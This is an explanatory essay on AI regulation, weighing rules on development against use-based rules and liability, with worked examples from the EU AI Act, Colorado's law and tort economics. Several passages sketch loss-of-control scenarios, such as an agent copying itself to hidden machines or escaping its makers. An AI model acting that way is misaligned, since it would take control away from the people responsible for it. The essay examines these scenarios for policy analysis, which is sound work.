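# Regulating AI development or its consequences, and the role of existential-risk warnings

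## What it means to regulate development or consequences

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) means the laws and official rules that govern how companies build AI and how people use it. Much of the debate is about whether the law should control how companies develop AI, or leave development alone and deal with the consequences, such as a biased hiring tool or a hacked hospital. Warnings that future AI systems could escape human control, and at worst wipe out humanity, have made this choice more important. Both positions are vaguer than they sound, because "development" covers several kinds of work and "consequences" can mean either what people do with AI or the harm that results.

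### The stages of an AI system's life

In a hypothetical case, a company sets out to build a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software on its own once a person has given it a task. Its researchers try out designs in small experiments. The company then trains a network of adjustable numbers on a vast amount of text and code until the network can produce working code. Testers find that the agent is good at spotting security holes. The company's engineers use the agent for four months, partly to write software for training the next model, and then the company sells access to the public. A customer tells the agent that he is checking his own network for weaknesses, but directs it to a hospital's network. The agent gets in, copies patient records and disables the appointment system for three days.

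Regulation could have applied at any stage of that story: research, training, internal deployment (the company's use of its own model), release, use by others, or harm. Release means making a model available to people outside the company, as a service or as downloadable files. Development covers everything before release, including testing and internal deployment. Internal deployment is easy to overlook because no customer has used the product yet, but the agent is already running code on real machines.

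A rule also has to specify what it applies to. An AI model is the set of numbers produced by training, together with the design that arranges them. An AI system is what the customer uses, which includes the model, an interface, and any instructions, filters and tools the company has added. These definitions follow *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which collected existing definitions from research papers, standards and government documents. It found 83 for "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 for "AI model" and related terms. The shortage of model definitions matters because the European Union's AI Act gives different duties to model providers and system providers.

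Sun and colleagues give the example of AlienChat, a Chinese app whose developers were convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed the makers of the system, not the underlying model, because it found that the system's other components had drawn out the behaviour. The hospital could face the same question, since the fault may lie in the model's skill at breaking into networks or in a careless check on whose network the customer had named. If one firm trained the model and another built the agent, the answer determines which one is held responsible.

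The model in this story is a general-purpose model, meaning that it can perform many different tasks, such as tutoring children or drafting contracts, and that people can build it into many products. If it is among the most capable general-purpose models of its day, it is also a frontier model, but only until better ones arrive.

### Before harm and after it

Lawyers distinguish ex ante rules, which apply before harm occurs, from ex post rules, which apply afterward. In *The Developing Law of AI* (2023), Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, uses this distinction to separate risk regulation from liability. Risk regulation applies in advance, usually relies on an expert agency, and tries to reduce harm across society while accepting some risk for the sake of the benefits. Liability compensates individuals for specific injuries.

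An ex ante rule can regulate use rather than development. For example, a rule that forbids a clinic to use a diagnostic program until someone has checked its accuracy applies before any patient is harmed, but it governs the program's use. The draft EU AI Act that Kaminski examined worked largely this way. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, put demanding duties on high-risk uses, and left the rest mostly to companies' own governance.

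A politician who promises to "regulate the consequences" of AI may mean either of two policies. Use-based rules set requirements for an application, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, whichever model it uses, and firms must meet them whether or not their products ever hurt anyone. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. A firm subject only to liability can sell what it likes, but must pay if a victim wins in court.

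"Regulate development" covers an even wider range of policies. The mildest require a company to tell a government office that it is training a large model, and perhaps what its tests found. A stricter law might require outside testing or a licence. The strictest would forbid some training altogether. Kaminski's account shows why a ban differs in kind from the other measures. Risk regulation assumes that society will have the technology and tries to make it tolerable, whereas a ban does not make that assumption. Someone can therefore support every reporting duty and oppose a ban on training without contradiction.

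Kaminski warns against separating these approaches too sharply, and thinks good risk regulation should borrow from both bans and liability. An agency could license a product and revoke the licence if it turns out to cause harm, which requires someone to monitor the product after release. Lawsuits can uncover documents that regulators never saw, and what courts learn can inform later rules.

### What each kind of rule would ask of the coding agent

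No particular country's law lies behind the duties below. They are typical of each approach.

| Stage | Rules on development and release | Use-based rules | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and training | Report the training run; under the strictest laws, obtain a licence or do not train | No duty | No payment due, though the prospect of a lawsuit may encourage care |
| Testing | Test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into networks, and keep the results | No duty, unless the company is preparing the agent for a regulated use | No payment due, but the results may become evidence |
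| Internal deployment | Limit what the agent can reach, log its actions, report serious incidents | Only the rules for whatever task the company gives it | Pay if the agent injures an outsider |
| Release | Assess the risks and reduce them, or obtain approval first | Check customers who want the agent for security testing | No payment due |
| Use by the customer | Watch for misuse; withdraw the agent if the regulator revokes approval | Obtain the network owner's permission before any test | No payment due |
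| Harm | Report the break-in; face a penalty for any broken duty | Face a penalty for testing without permission | Compensate the hospital, if a court finds the customer or the company responsible |

Most of the disagreement concerns the upper rows. During the four months of internal deployment, use-based rules and liability require almost nothing of the company unless an outsider gets hurt. This gap hardly matters if the danger begins with a dishonest customer, but it matters a good deal if an agent could do serious damage from inside the company or help build a successor that could.

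Duties on development have drawbacks, however. They fall on every company that trains such a model, including those whose customers never attack a hospital, and the regulator has to guess in advance which abilities deserve attention. Use-based rules are also weak in this case, because the customer lied. Breaking into a hospital's network is already a crime, whatever the tool, and a man who ignores that law may well ignore a rule requiring permission. Liability would at least give the hospital's lawyers a reason to demand the test records, which might show that the company knew what its agent could do.

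### Why neither end is easy

Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, examined the obstacles to regulating both AI development and its consequences before most legislatures had taken an interest. Nuclear and chemical plants are hard to hide, but AI research, he wrote, needs little visible infrastructure. Its contributors may live in different countries and build components years apart without knowing of one another, and outsiders may be unable to see how the finished product works. If a country imposed strict ex ante rules, firms might move the work abroad.

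Waiting for harm has a different problem, which is that victims may get nothing. Designers often want their systems to surprise them, so if a learning system later does something harmful, a court may decide that nobody could have foreseen it. Scherer's example of such a surprise is C-Path, a program for studying cancer tissue. It found, against the prevailing medical view, that the tissue around breast tumours predicted patients' outlook better than the cancerous cells did.

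Scherer still thought regulation was feasible, mainly because large companies were already investing heavily in the field. He reasoned that if computing power turned out to be crucial, governments and large corporations might for many years be the only bodies able to build the strongest systems, and regulators can find those bodies easily. This has held up well for frontier models, since few companies can afford the computing needed to train one. It holds less well once a company has released a model as downloadable files, because people anywhere can then alter it.

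His own proposal combined the two kinds of rule. An agency would certify AI systems. Makers and operators of certified systems would face limited liability, while those of uncertified systems would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had been careful. The coding company could sell its agent uncertified, but it could not then defend itself against the hospital's claim by showing that it had taken reasonable care.

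Requiring payment after the event works only if people can still stop the system and repair the damage. Scherer distinguished the loss of local control, when the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from the loss of general control, when nobody can. Suppose the agent keeps attacking after both the customer and the company have tried to stop it. If the owner of the data centre can still cut the power, the loss is local. If the agent has copied itself to machines that no one can find, the loss is general. In the debate over catastrophe, "loss of control" has the general sense, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it.

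Scherer pointed out that a system beyond anyone's control might pose little danger if its objectives happened to match the public's, though he thought such a match would be hard to secure. He reported the fear that a system able to improve its own programming might surpass its makers and pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. He concluded that the law has to act ex ante if such systems are more than a theoretical possibility. He thought control should concern even people who find this scenario implausible. Trading programs already bought and sold shares faster than any human could intervene, and in the "flash crash" of 2010 their interaction did enormous economic damage within a very short time.

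Ex ante regulators can fail at this too. Kaminski recalls officials who were aware that they didn't know whether buried nuclear waste would stay put, but treated the chance of a leak as zero. The rock turned out to have fractures that let water through.

### How the question arose

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, called for some regulatory oversight of AI as early as 2014, in an interview that Scherer quotes. In July 2017 he raised the idea at a meeting of American state governors. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* (Morris, 2017) reports that he told them AI threatened civilisation as a whole in a way that car accidents, plane crashes and faulty drugs had not, so rules made in reaction to harm would come too late. He also argued that a regulator has to make every team pause, because a company that slows down on its own to check its work will hear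 from shareholders that its rivals are moving faster.

Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, replied that he was surprised to hear a call for rules "before we know exactly what we're dealing with", according to KUER's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook, argued that the wish to dominate has nothing to do with intelligence, and that people who expect machines to take over are projecting. John Hickenlooper of Colorado was more receptive. He argued for regulating early because regulating an established industry means taking something away from people who already have it, which is a political reason that does not depend on catastrophe.

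The technology companies responded that autumn through the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group that published principles for AI policy. Its members included Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, Intel and Microsoft, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Associations Now (2017) quoted the ITI's advice that governments should look at their existing tools and "use caution before adopting new laws". Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said more bluntly that it was too early, and asked, "What would you regulate around artificial intelligence today?" His remark is collected in Verdict AI's *From the Influencers*.

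That was a fair question at the time. When ITI (2018) repeated its advice to the US government, it observed that many emerging AI technologies were designed to perform a specific task, and the law governing that task is a sensible place to start when regulating such a tool. General-purpose models weaken the reply but don't refute it. A regulator can examine these models before anyone has settled on a use, but still needs to know what to look for.

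In November 2023, when Britain held an international summit on AI safety, Musk seemed to take both sides on regulation. He told reporters that it was too early to regulate and that governments needed "insight before you do oversight", according to the BBC's *Elon Musk says it is too early to start regulating AI*. Then, on stage with the British prime minister, he renewed his call for regulation and said that "having a referee is a good thing" (Seal, 2023, *Elon Musk says AI regulation 'will be annoying'*). These remarks are compatible if regulation can take more than one form. KPBS's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017) reported that Musk had told the governors that year that the first step was for government to gain insight into current research. A duty to report on development would provide that insight years before any official had the power to halt a training run.

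The dispute has since spread well beyond Musk, helped by open letters in 2023 that warned of catastrophe and by the EU's adoption of the AI Act in 2024. It mixes two questions that should be kept separate. The first is where the law should act: on development, on release, on particular uses, or only after harm has occurred. The second is how much warnings of catastrophe should influence that choice. People who think human extinction is far-fetched may still want rules on internal deployment, because an agent that can break into a hospital's computer systems is dangerous enough to justify them. It is also possible to take the risk of extinction seriously and doubt that a licensing office would do anything to prevent it.

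## The case for regulating uses rather than models

One popular view is that the law should govern what people do with AI and leave the models alone. This became official policy in Britain, where a July 2022 government paper proposed to "regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself" and left the work to existing regulators, each in its own field (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the choice between regulating models and regulating uses as a key debate about frontier AI in the United States.

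The argument has four premises: a general-purpose model is neither safe nor dangerous apart from its use; harm depends on circumstances that only the deployer (the person or business that puts the system to use) can see; existing law already covers most harms; and rules on models burden research and small developers. People who accept all four can still disagree about policy. Some want strict new rules for risky uses, while others mainly want officials to enforce existing laws.

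### Why supporters would leave models alone

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, gave the fullest defence of the claim that safety is not a property of a model itself. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) responded to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and discussed licensing their developers. He wrote that a model is a mathematical function that turns one set of numbers into another, and that it affects nobody until someone connects it to a system that can act. Nobody can make a computer that can't be used to email a blackmail threat, and he thought a general-purpose model was the same sort of device. He argued that the only way to guarantee nobody misuses such a model is to let nobody use it directly and offer the public a restricted service instead. He feared that this would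 leave enormous power with the few companies that held the full models.

Howard concluded that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity", which goes further than his premise allows. By his own definition, a company uses a model when it makes the model part of a working system, so the coding agent in the earlier example was already in use during the four months when only its makers had it. A use-based law could cover those months, but legislators would have to add "building the next model" to a list of regulated uses that normally contains things like hiring and health care.

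The premise about context is easier to accept. A program built to rank restaurant reviews can do harm if somebody uses it to rank job applicants. Engler (2022), in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, argued that the EU was focusing too narrowly on general-purpose models and neglecting how companies deployed high-risk AI. An article in Fortune (2026) applied the same idea to testing before release, arguing that testers would have to anticipate every harmful task, tool and setting, including tools not yet invented. The article proposed continuous evaluation in real use and compared this to how the law governs driving and medical practice.

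That comparison partly undermines the argument, because drivers and doctors have to pass examinations before they start. A driving test can't cover every road, but it still keeps some dangerous people from driving. The developer, as well as the deployer, has information that matters. A hospital knows its patients, but the developer knows how it trained the model and what the model did in tests. Ritchie and colleagues point out that customers often lack this information.

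Before general-purpose models became widespread, the law professor Chris Reed argued in *How should we regulate artificial intelligence?* (2018) that it was too early for a general system of AI regulation. Existing law already holds people responsible for what happens, including by making them pay for harm afterwards. Reed proposed a policy of "masterly inactivity", which meant relying on that law and adding new rules only where AI clearly created risks it could not handle.

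Reed attached the condition that the makers of AI must be able to explain its decisions. If the aim is to compensate the victim of a wrong decision, an explanation after the event is often enough, and experts can often produce one by analysing what the system did. Explaining in advance how a system will decide is harder, and a law requiring it could rule out some techniques, including neural networks. Reed would therefore require advance explanations only where AI threatened fundamental rights or where the public needed reassurance. Today's general-purpose models are neural networks. How far his argument supports inactivity today therefore depends on how well their makers can explain them after something goes wrong.

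Petit and De Cooman (2020), in *Models of Law and Regulation for AI*, illustrate the choice with an alien who lands on a planet where the shops sell only suits for humans. Somebody must decide whether a ready-made suit will fit, whether to alter one, or whether to leave him naked. The ready-made suit represents applying existing law to AI. They call this approach reactive, since it usually starts from a dispute over a particular use, and list irrelevance as its weakness.

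Matt Perault of a16z, a venture capital firm, is more confident that existing laws fit AI. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) observes that laws against fraud and civil-rights violations contain no exception for AI, so governments should train prosecutors and help agencies share information. Similarly, the law punishes a man who attacks someone with a hammer, but doesn't separately regulate how hammers are made. Perault's main worry is the burden on small firms. A large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to a complicated law, but a start-up can't, so rules on models would protect the biggest developers from competition.

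His employer, a16z, has a financial interest because it invests in technology start-ups, and rules that raise their costs may reduce its returns. He could still be right, but he gives no figures for the costs. Howard raised a similar concern about liability in April 2024, in a passage that the programmer Willison (2024) reposted on his blog. Howard wrote that if the makers of general-purpose tools had to pay for other people's misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could make such tools.

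How serious this worry is depends on which models the law covers. A duty on every model would burden university researchers and two-person companies. Supporters of frontier regulation answer that a government can regulate only a handful of the riskiest models and leave most AI companies unaffected. A start-up that builds a product on another company's frontier model would then have no new duties, although it might pay more for access.

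### A hiring tool under two laws

Howard supported the draft EU AI Act's rules on high-risk applications, and hiring illustrates what such rules involve. Suppose an employer with offices in Munich and Denver buys a program that ranks job applicants. A start-up built the program on another company's general-purpose model. The recruiter interviews the top ten, and an applicant ranked forty-first gets a rejection.

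The EU AI Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use. Before selling the program for use in Munich, the start-up will have to identify its risks and reduce them, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation, make the program keep logs, and design it so that a person can oversee it. The start-up will then assess its own compliance. The employer will have to assign a competent person to oversee the program, monitor its performance, and tell applicants that the program is in use. The applicant may ask for an explanation of the program's part in her rejection.

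She cannot rely on any of this yet. The duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force that July postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

Colorado has had even more trouble. Its first AI law, passed in 2024, would have required reasonable care from developers and deployers of high-risk systems, as well as annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It never took effect. The governor signed a lighter replacement on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the original was due to start, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reported.

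The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers important decisions about people in employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. The law applies to a program if its output is more than a trivial factor in such a decision and affects the result. The ranking in Denver clearly qualifies. The employer is not exempt just because a recruiter made the final choice, since the law has no general exception for human review, as BCLP's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) explains.

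In Denver, the employer would have to notify the applicant that it uses such a program. A prominent link on its careers page would be enough. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it would have to describe the decision and the program's role in it in plain language, and tell her how to find out which program it was, who made it and what kinds of personal data it used. If the program had misread the dates on her CV, she could have them corrected, but she could not demand a better score. She could also ask for a review by a trained person with the power to reverse the decision, who would have to look at the relevant evidence and could not simply defer to the ranking.

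The employer may refuse a human review that is not "commercially reasonable". According to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the state's final rules let the employer weigh factors such as cost and the availability of qualified staff against the possible harm to the applicant, but it must back a refusal with specific evidence. The start-up must tell the employer the program's purpose, the kinds of data used to train it, and its known limitations. These are mostly duties to disclose, keep records and reconsider. Unlike the EU's rules, they do not make the start-up reduce the program's risks before selling it.

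The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's Department of Law adopted its final rules on 19 November 2026. Enforcement may start later because xAI, the AI company Musk founded, has challenged the law in federal court. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the law. The attorney general cannot enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that motion, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so the applicant could not sue under it, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law, Substantially Reducing Obligations On Employers* (2026). The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff.

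Even this lighter law drew complaints about cost. An October 2026 draft of the rules presumed that a ranking had influenced a decision if the recruiter saw it and the decision matched it (National Law Review, *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus*, 2026). In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state to narrow that presumption and to give businesses at least twelve months after publication of the final rules. He also objected that the state had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs.

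Perault makes much the same complaint about rules on models, which suggests that both kinds of rule impose this burden. A use-based law applies to every employer, landlord and lender that buys the relevant software, and there are far more of those than companies training frontier models. Mondaq notes that Colorado's definition is broad enough to include software that employers were using long before the recent growth of AI. Use-based rules spare the developers of general-purpose models but move much of the cost to their customers.

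### Lawbreakers, hidden uses and shared flaws

The hiring example suits use-based rules because the employer is a lawful business that regulators can find and that has a reputation to protect, and the person affected by a mistake can complain. The customer who used the coding agent to attack a hospital was already breaking the law. Perault would have prosecutors charge him, and the prospect of prison does deter some people, but prosecution would come after the hospital had lost its appointment system.

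Howard proposed protecting the targets. If a criminal could use a benchtop DNA printer to make a dangerous pathogen, he argued, governments should secure the printers. That would be a big job, but a smaller one than restricting the world's computers. He also thought that anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure should have to disclose it, and that some connections should require safety checks and audits beforehand. He argued that AI should help defenders here, because a system must be able to identify a weak point before it can attack it.

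This works better for DNA printers than for hospitals. A hospital may know which old machines are vulnerable and still lack the money or staff to replace them, so being told about the weakness first doesn't help much. But the developer can change the training data or teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Ritchie and colleagues give this as one reason to regulate developers as well. Refusals offer less protection in a downloadable model because a criminal can retrain it. A rule on development would therefore work best against this customer if the agent were available only as a service.

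Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objected that regulating use requires officials to check on everyone's use of everything, which naturally leads to universal surveillance, whereas a laboratory can handle rules on the technology by itself. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* quotes this objection and calls it a serious misunderstanding. Howard had made the same objection to regulating models. He wrote that the chips that train models also run computer games, so people could pool their machines to train a model together, and a government would have to monitor personal computers to prevent this.

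Colorado's law shows that officials can regulate uses without watching everyone. The employer tells the applicant about the program, and she can alert the attorney general if something seems wrong. But this only works if the employer is honest. A recruiter might paste fifty CVs into an ordinary chatbot and ask which to reject. The law probably covers him, because its exemption for chatbots does not apply when someone intends to use one for such a decision, but the applicant receives a standard rejection and has no reason to suspect that a chatbot was involved.

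Training a frontier model is much harder to hide than that. Ritchie and colleagues calculate that the computation used to train the most capable models grew by a factor of 786 million between 2010 and May 2024. Howard was right that determined amateurs could train models without a government knowing, but a regulator concerned only with the frontier would not need to search people's homes. Internal deployment is less visible, and no public notice or rejected applicant will reveal it.

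The hardest case for use-based rules is a flaw that many products share. Suppose the start-up's program is built on a general-purpose model that marks down anyone with a year missing from their employment history, which would disadvantage people who had taken parental leave. Thousands of other hiring programs may use the same model. Each employer sees only its own applicants, and each software company only its own customers, so all of them might mistake a shared flaw for a local one.

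Colorado's law would do little to expose it. The start-up must disclose limitations it knows about, but it may not know about this one. The company that trained the model counts as a developer only if it made or marketed the model for such decisions, and not if somebody built the model into a hiring program without the company's actual knowledge. Ritchie and colleagues compare the makers of widely used models to the largest banks, which governments regulate at source because so much depends on them. They admit that this reason for regulating developers is more speculative than their others, since it assumes that much of the economy will come to rely on a few models.

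Use-based regulation can be extended to cover flaws shared across uses. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulators look at the entire chain of risk behind a use, not just the AI system. A hiring law written this way could require the model's maker to investigate the complaint about missing years. But if the same company also supplies schools, banks and clinics, it would owe a separate set of duties under the law for each. In its 2021 strategy, the British government listed contradictory demands from different regulators and overlapping mandates among the drawbacks of its own approach. For faults in the model itself, placing one set of duties on its maker could well be cheaper.

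### The comparison with medicines

Ritchie and colleagues attribute the argument for regulating applications rather than models to Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who also runs a fund that starts AI companies. They reply that the law can regulate both, as it does with medicines and aircraft. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe enough before selling it, a doctor must prescribe it appropriately, and a patient may not resell it. Aircraft manufacturers must meet design standards, airlines must maintain the aircraft, and pilots must fly them competently. Anderljung, one of Ritchie's two co-authors, also led the white paper that Howard attacked, so the reply comes from the other side of the debate.

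The reply shows that regulating uses does not make it odd or redundant to regulate the product as well, but it does not establish that general-purpose models need such rules. Defenders of use-based regulation can point out that regulators approve a medicine for particular conditions, and trials can measure how well it treats them and with what side effects. A general-purpose model is not made for particular uses, so no trial could show that it was safe for tutoring, contract drafting, network security and every other job that a customer might find for it.

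Ritchie and colleagues briefly mention a better comparison, the common one between AI and electricity. Electricity is useful for almost everything and governments regulate it heavily, so being general-purpose is evidently no exemption. But the rules on electricity also suggest a limit to what regulating the technology itself can achieve. A faulty cable can kill whether it supplies a kettle or a hospital scanner, so it makes sense to regulate the cable, but the scanner also needs its own safety rules. Similarly, a model's skill at breaking into computer networks is a danger in any product, and a developer can test for it once. But testing the underlying model can't settle whether a ranking treats job applicants fairly, because that depends on the job, the applicants and how the recruiter uses the list.

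Defenders of regulating uses have a stronger argument about cost, and Ritchie and colleagues concede that it carries more weight than the objection about uses. If AI is important to economic growth, a government should hesitate before burdening the companies that develop it. They answer that most of the gains will probably come from people using AI throughout the economy, so widespread adoption matters more than low barriers to advanced development. If so, a badly designed law on uses could do more economic damage than a modest duty on a few developers, because it would fall on the adopters. Ritchie and colleagues also accept that developers might leave the British market if Britain imposed duties that they did not already meet elsewhere.

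The British government seems to have come to see the use-based approach as incomplete. In March 2023 ministers said it would be premature to regulate the models behind products such as ChatGPT. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired a parliamentary committee on AI, objected that the plan would leave development unregulated wherever no regulator existed. By February 2024 the same government expected every country to eventually want some mandatory rules on how companies design and develop highly capable general-purpose systems. The Labour Party then won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. It had still not introduced those rules when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025. They suggest that ministers may have feared losing foreign investment, particularly from the United States.

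## Liability for harm and its limits

Reed's advice to add few new rules for AI relied on the courts, which can make people pay for the harm they cause. Payment compensates the victim and should also prevent some harm, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a financial reason to avoid them. Suppose a product has a one in ten chance of causing $10 million of damage. The expected harm is $1 million, so a company that must pay in full should be willing to spend up to that to remove the risk. No official needs to choose the precautions. If they all cost too much, the company will go ahead only if it expects to gain more than $1 million from the product.

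This reasoning comes from the economics of tort law, the law under which people sue for injuries that others have caused. It assumes that the victims will sue, that they will win, and that the company will be able to pay, all of which are less certain when AI causes the harm.

### When liability is enough

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) argued that the choice between liability and direct safety regulation should depend on whether the company or the government knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

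Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company that built the coding agent, which usually knows more about it than an outside official, who may demand the wrong ones. This advantage shrinks if the law makes the company hand over its test results, and it disappears if the company doesn't understand its own model either. Liability also tends to cost less to run, since courts act only after something goes wrong, while inspectors need salaries every year. But only a few companies train frontier models, so inspecting them might not cost much.

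The other two considerations favour regulation. A rule that requires a safeguard applies to a company regardless of how much money it has or whether anyone could trace the harm to it. The job applicant may never sue over the hidden flaw that lowered her ranking, because she doesn't know it exists. A hospital that is hacked may be unable to tell which company's model the hacker used.

Shavell, a legal economist at Harvard, concluded that liability is suited to ordinary accidents, while activities with serious hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints. His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), showed that each system reduces risk imperfectly, because regulators lack knowledge and companies may escape suit or be unable to pay. Using both is generally better than using either alone. A company that has met the official standard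 but must still pay for any harm has a reason to deal with dangers the regulator missed.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a company's model will cause $100 billion of damage, perhaps by disabling payment systems in several countries. The expected harm is $1 billion. The company has $20 billion in assets and can't lose more than that, so its expected payment is 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million. Other people bear the remaining $800 million of expected harm.

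Now suppose a safeguard costing $500 million would cut the chance of disaster to 0.1%. It would reduce the expected harm by $900 million, so it is well worth buying from the public's point of view. But it would reduce the company's expected payment by only $180 million, so a company that cared only about money would not buy it.

The company has even less reason to limit the size of a disaster. If another safeguard would cut the damage from $100 billion to $50 billion, the company would gain nothing from it, since either sum would bankrupt it. A much richer company might be able to pay the full $100 billion but face victims who would sue successfully only one time in five. Its expected payment is also $0.2 billion, but halving the damage would halve that payment. The richer company therefore has some reason to make a disaster smaller, though, like the first, it still has too little reason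 to be careful.

A negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, can work better than strict liability against a company that can't pay in full. Suppose the first safeguard cost $190 million instead of $500 million. Under strict liability, it would still save the company only $180 million. Under negligence, a company that bought it would owe nothing if the disaster happened anyway, so it would save the whole $200 million and the safeguard would be worth buying. But the court must be able to say what reasonable care required, which is hard for frontier models because nobody has much experience of which precautions work.

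Extinction is the extreme case. No plaintiff, court or bank account would remain, so the expected payment is zero however rich the company is. Its executives would also die, which gives them a reason for caution even without a law. But executives who think the risk is small, or who expect a rival to build the same system anyway, may still go ahead, and everyone else would bear almost all of the loss.

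### Weil's answer: charge for the catastrophe in advance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, accepts this diagnosis but still wants to rely on liability. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. He proposes that when a smaller, related accident occurs, courts make the company pay punitive damages, on top of compensation, to reflect the catastrophe it risked.

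In the example, the public bears $0.8 billion of expected harm that the company will never pay for. Suppose the same weakness in the model also has a 20% chance of causing a $100 million accident before any disaster. If a court hearing the accident case adds $4 billion in punitive damages, the company's expected payment rises by 20% of $4 billion, which equals the missing $0.8 billion. The company can calculate this before it releases the model, so it now has a reason to buy the $500 million safeguard, provided the safeguard also makes the smaller accident less likely.

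The idea extends an older use of punitive damages, described in Shavell's survey of the field, *Liability for Accidents* (2005). If victims successfully sue over only one accident in five, a court can multiply the award by five so that the company pays the right amount on average. Weil applies similar reasoning to accidents that would leave nobody able to sue.

US law would have to change for this to work. Weil's summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, identifies two obstacles: victims must prove negligence, and the law greatly limits punitive damages. He would replace negligence with strict liability, which the law already applies to activities it considers abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he argues for treating frontier AI development in much the same way. By February 2026 his framework also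 included compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous abilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

One objection is that companies would avoid the lawsuits without avoiding the catastrophe. In the example, a company that patched the model just enough to cut the chance of the smaller accident from 20% to 2% would avoid nine-tenths of the expected punitive damages, even if the chance of disaster stayed at 1%. The patch would also make it less likely that a smaller accident happened that might have alerted everyone else to the danger. Weil agrees that this could happen, so he would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way of preventing the smaller accident would also have reduced the catastrophic risk.

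The attack on the hospital shows how that test might work. If the cheapest way to prevent it was to check the customer's identity, the company would owe no punitive damages, because an identity check does nothing to stop an agent from escaping its makers. If the cheapest way was to train the agent to stay inside the network it had permission to enter, that training might also make an escape less likely, and the company could owe punitive damages. The distinction is sensible, but a court would have to decide how a precaution the company didn't take would have affected the risk of an escape, when no such escape has ever happened.

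The court would also need to estimate the probability of extinction. *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview (Filan, 2024), discusses how people disagree about the size of the risk. No experiment can show which estimate is closer, and the choice would greatly affect awards. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, the expected loss is $80 billion at a one-in-a-million chance of extinction and $80 million at one in a billion. With a 20% chance of the smaller accident, punitive damages would be $400 billion on the first estimate and $400 million on the second.

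The larger award would also be twenty times what the company owns, which brings back the original problem in a milder form. A company with $20 billion that faces a 20% chance of losing everything has an expected loss of $4 billion, compared with $0.2 billion when only the disaster itself could bankrupt it. Weil's method could therefore make a company much more cautious even if the company never bore the whole risk.

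US constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is forty times the compensation. If the first serious failure is the catastrophe itself, courts will also have had no earlier case in which to award damages for the risk of it.

Weil considers his proposals much more controversial than his account of existing law. He reports that most critics doubt either that AI poses a catastrophic risk or that legislatures would adopt his ideas. Others accept the risk but give liability a smaller role. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) was a reply to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who thought tort law should mostly serve as a "gap-filler" until regulators had proper powers.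 Weil argued that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on others without bearing the cost.

The gap-filler view looks stronger for the worst risks. Under Weil's method, somebody has to estimate the danger and identify the precautions that would have reduced it. An agency with access to the model could attempt this before release, whereas a jury would do it years later, and only if a suitable accident had happened. Weil's case for strict liability is much easier to accept for harms that a company can pay for.

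### Unforeseen hazards and insurance

The law and economics scholar Mitja Kovac raised the further difficulty that autonomous AI may create hazards its designers never contemplated. The threat of liability can't lead a company to take a specific precaution against a hazard it hasn't imagined. Under negligence, the company may also avoid paying because, as Scherer warned, a court may find the harm unforeseeable. Strict liability removes that defense and gives the company a reason to look for unknown dangers or release its model more slowly. But the company still won't know what to look for, and a regulator who knows no more than the company does can't tell it.

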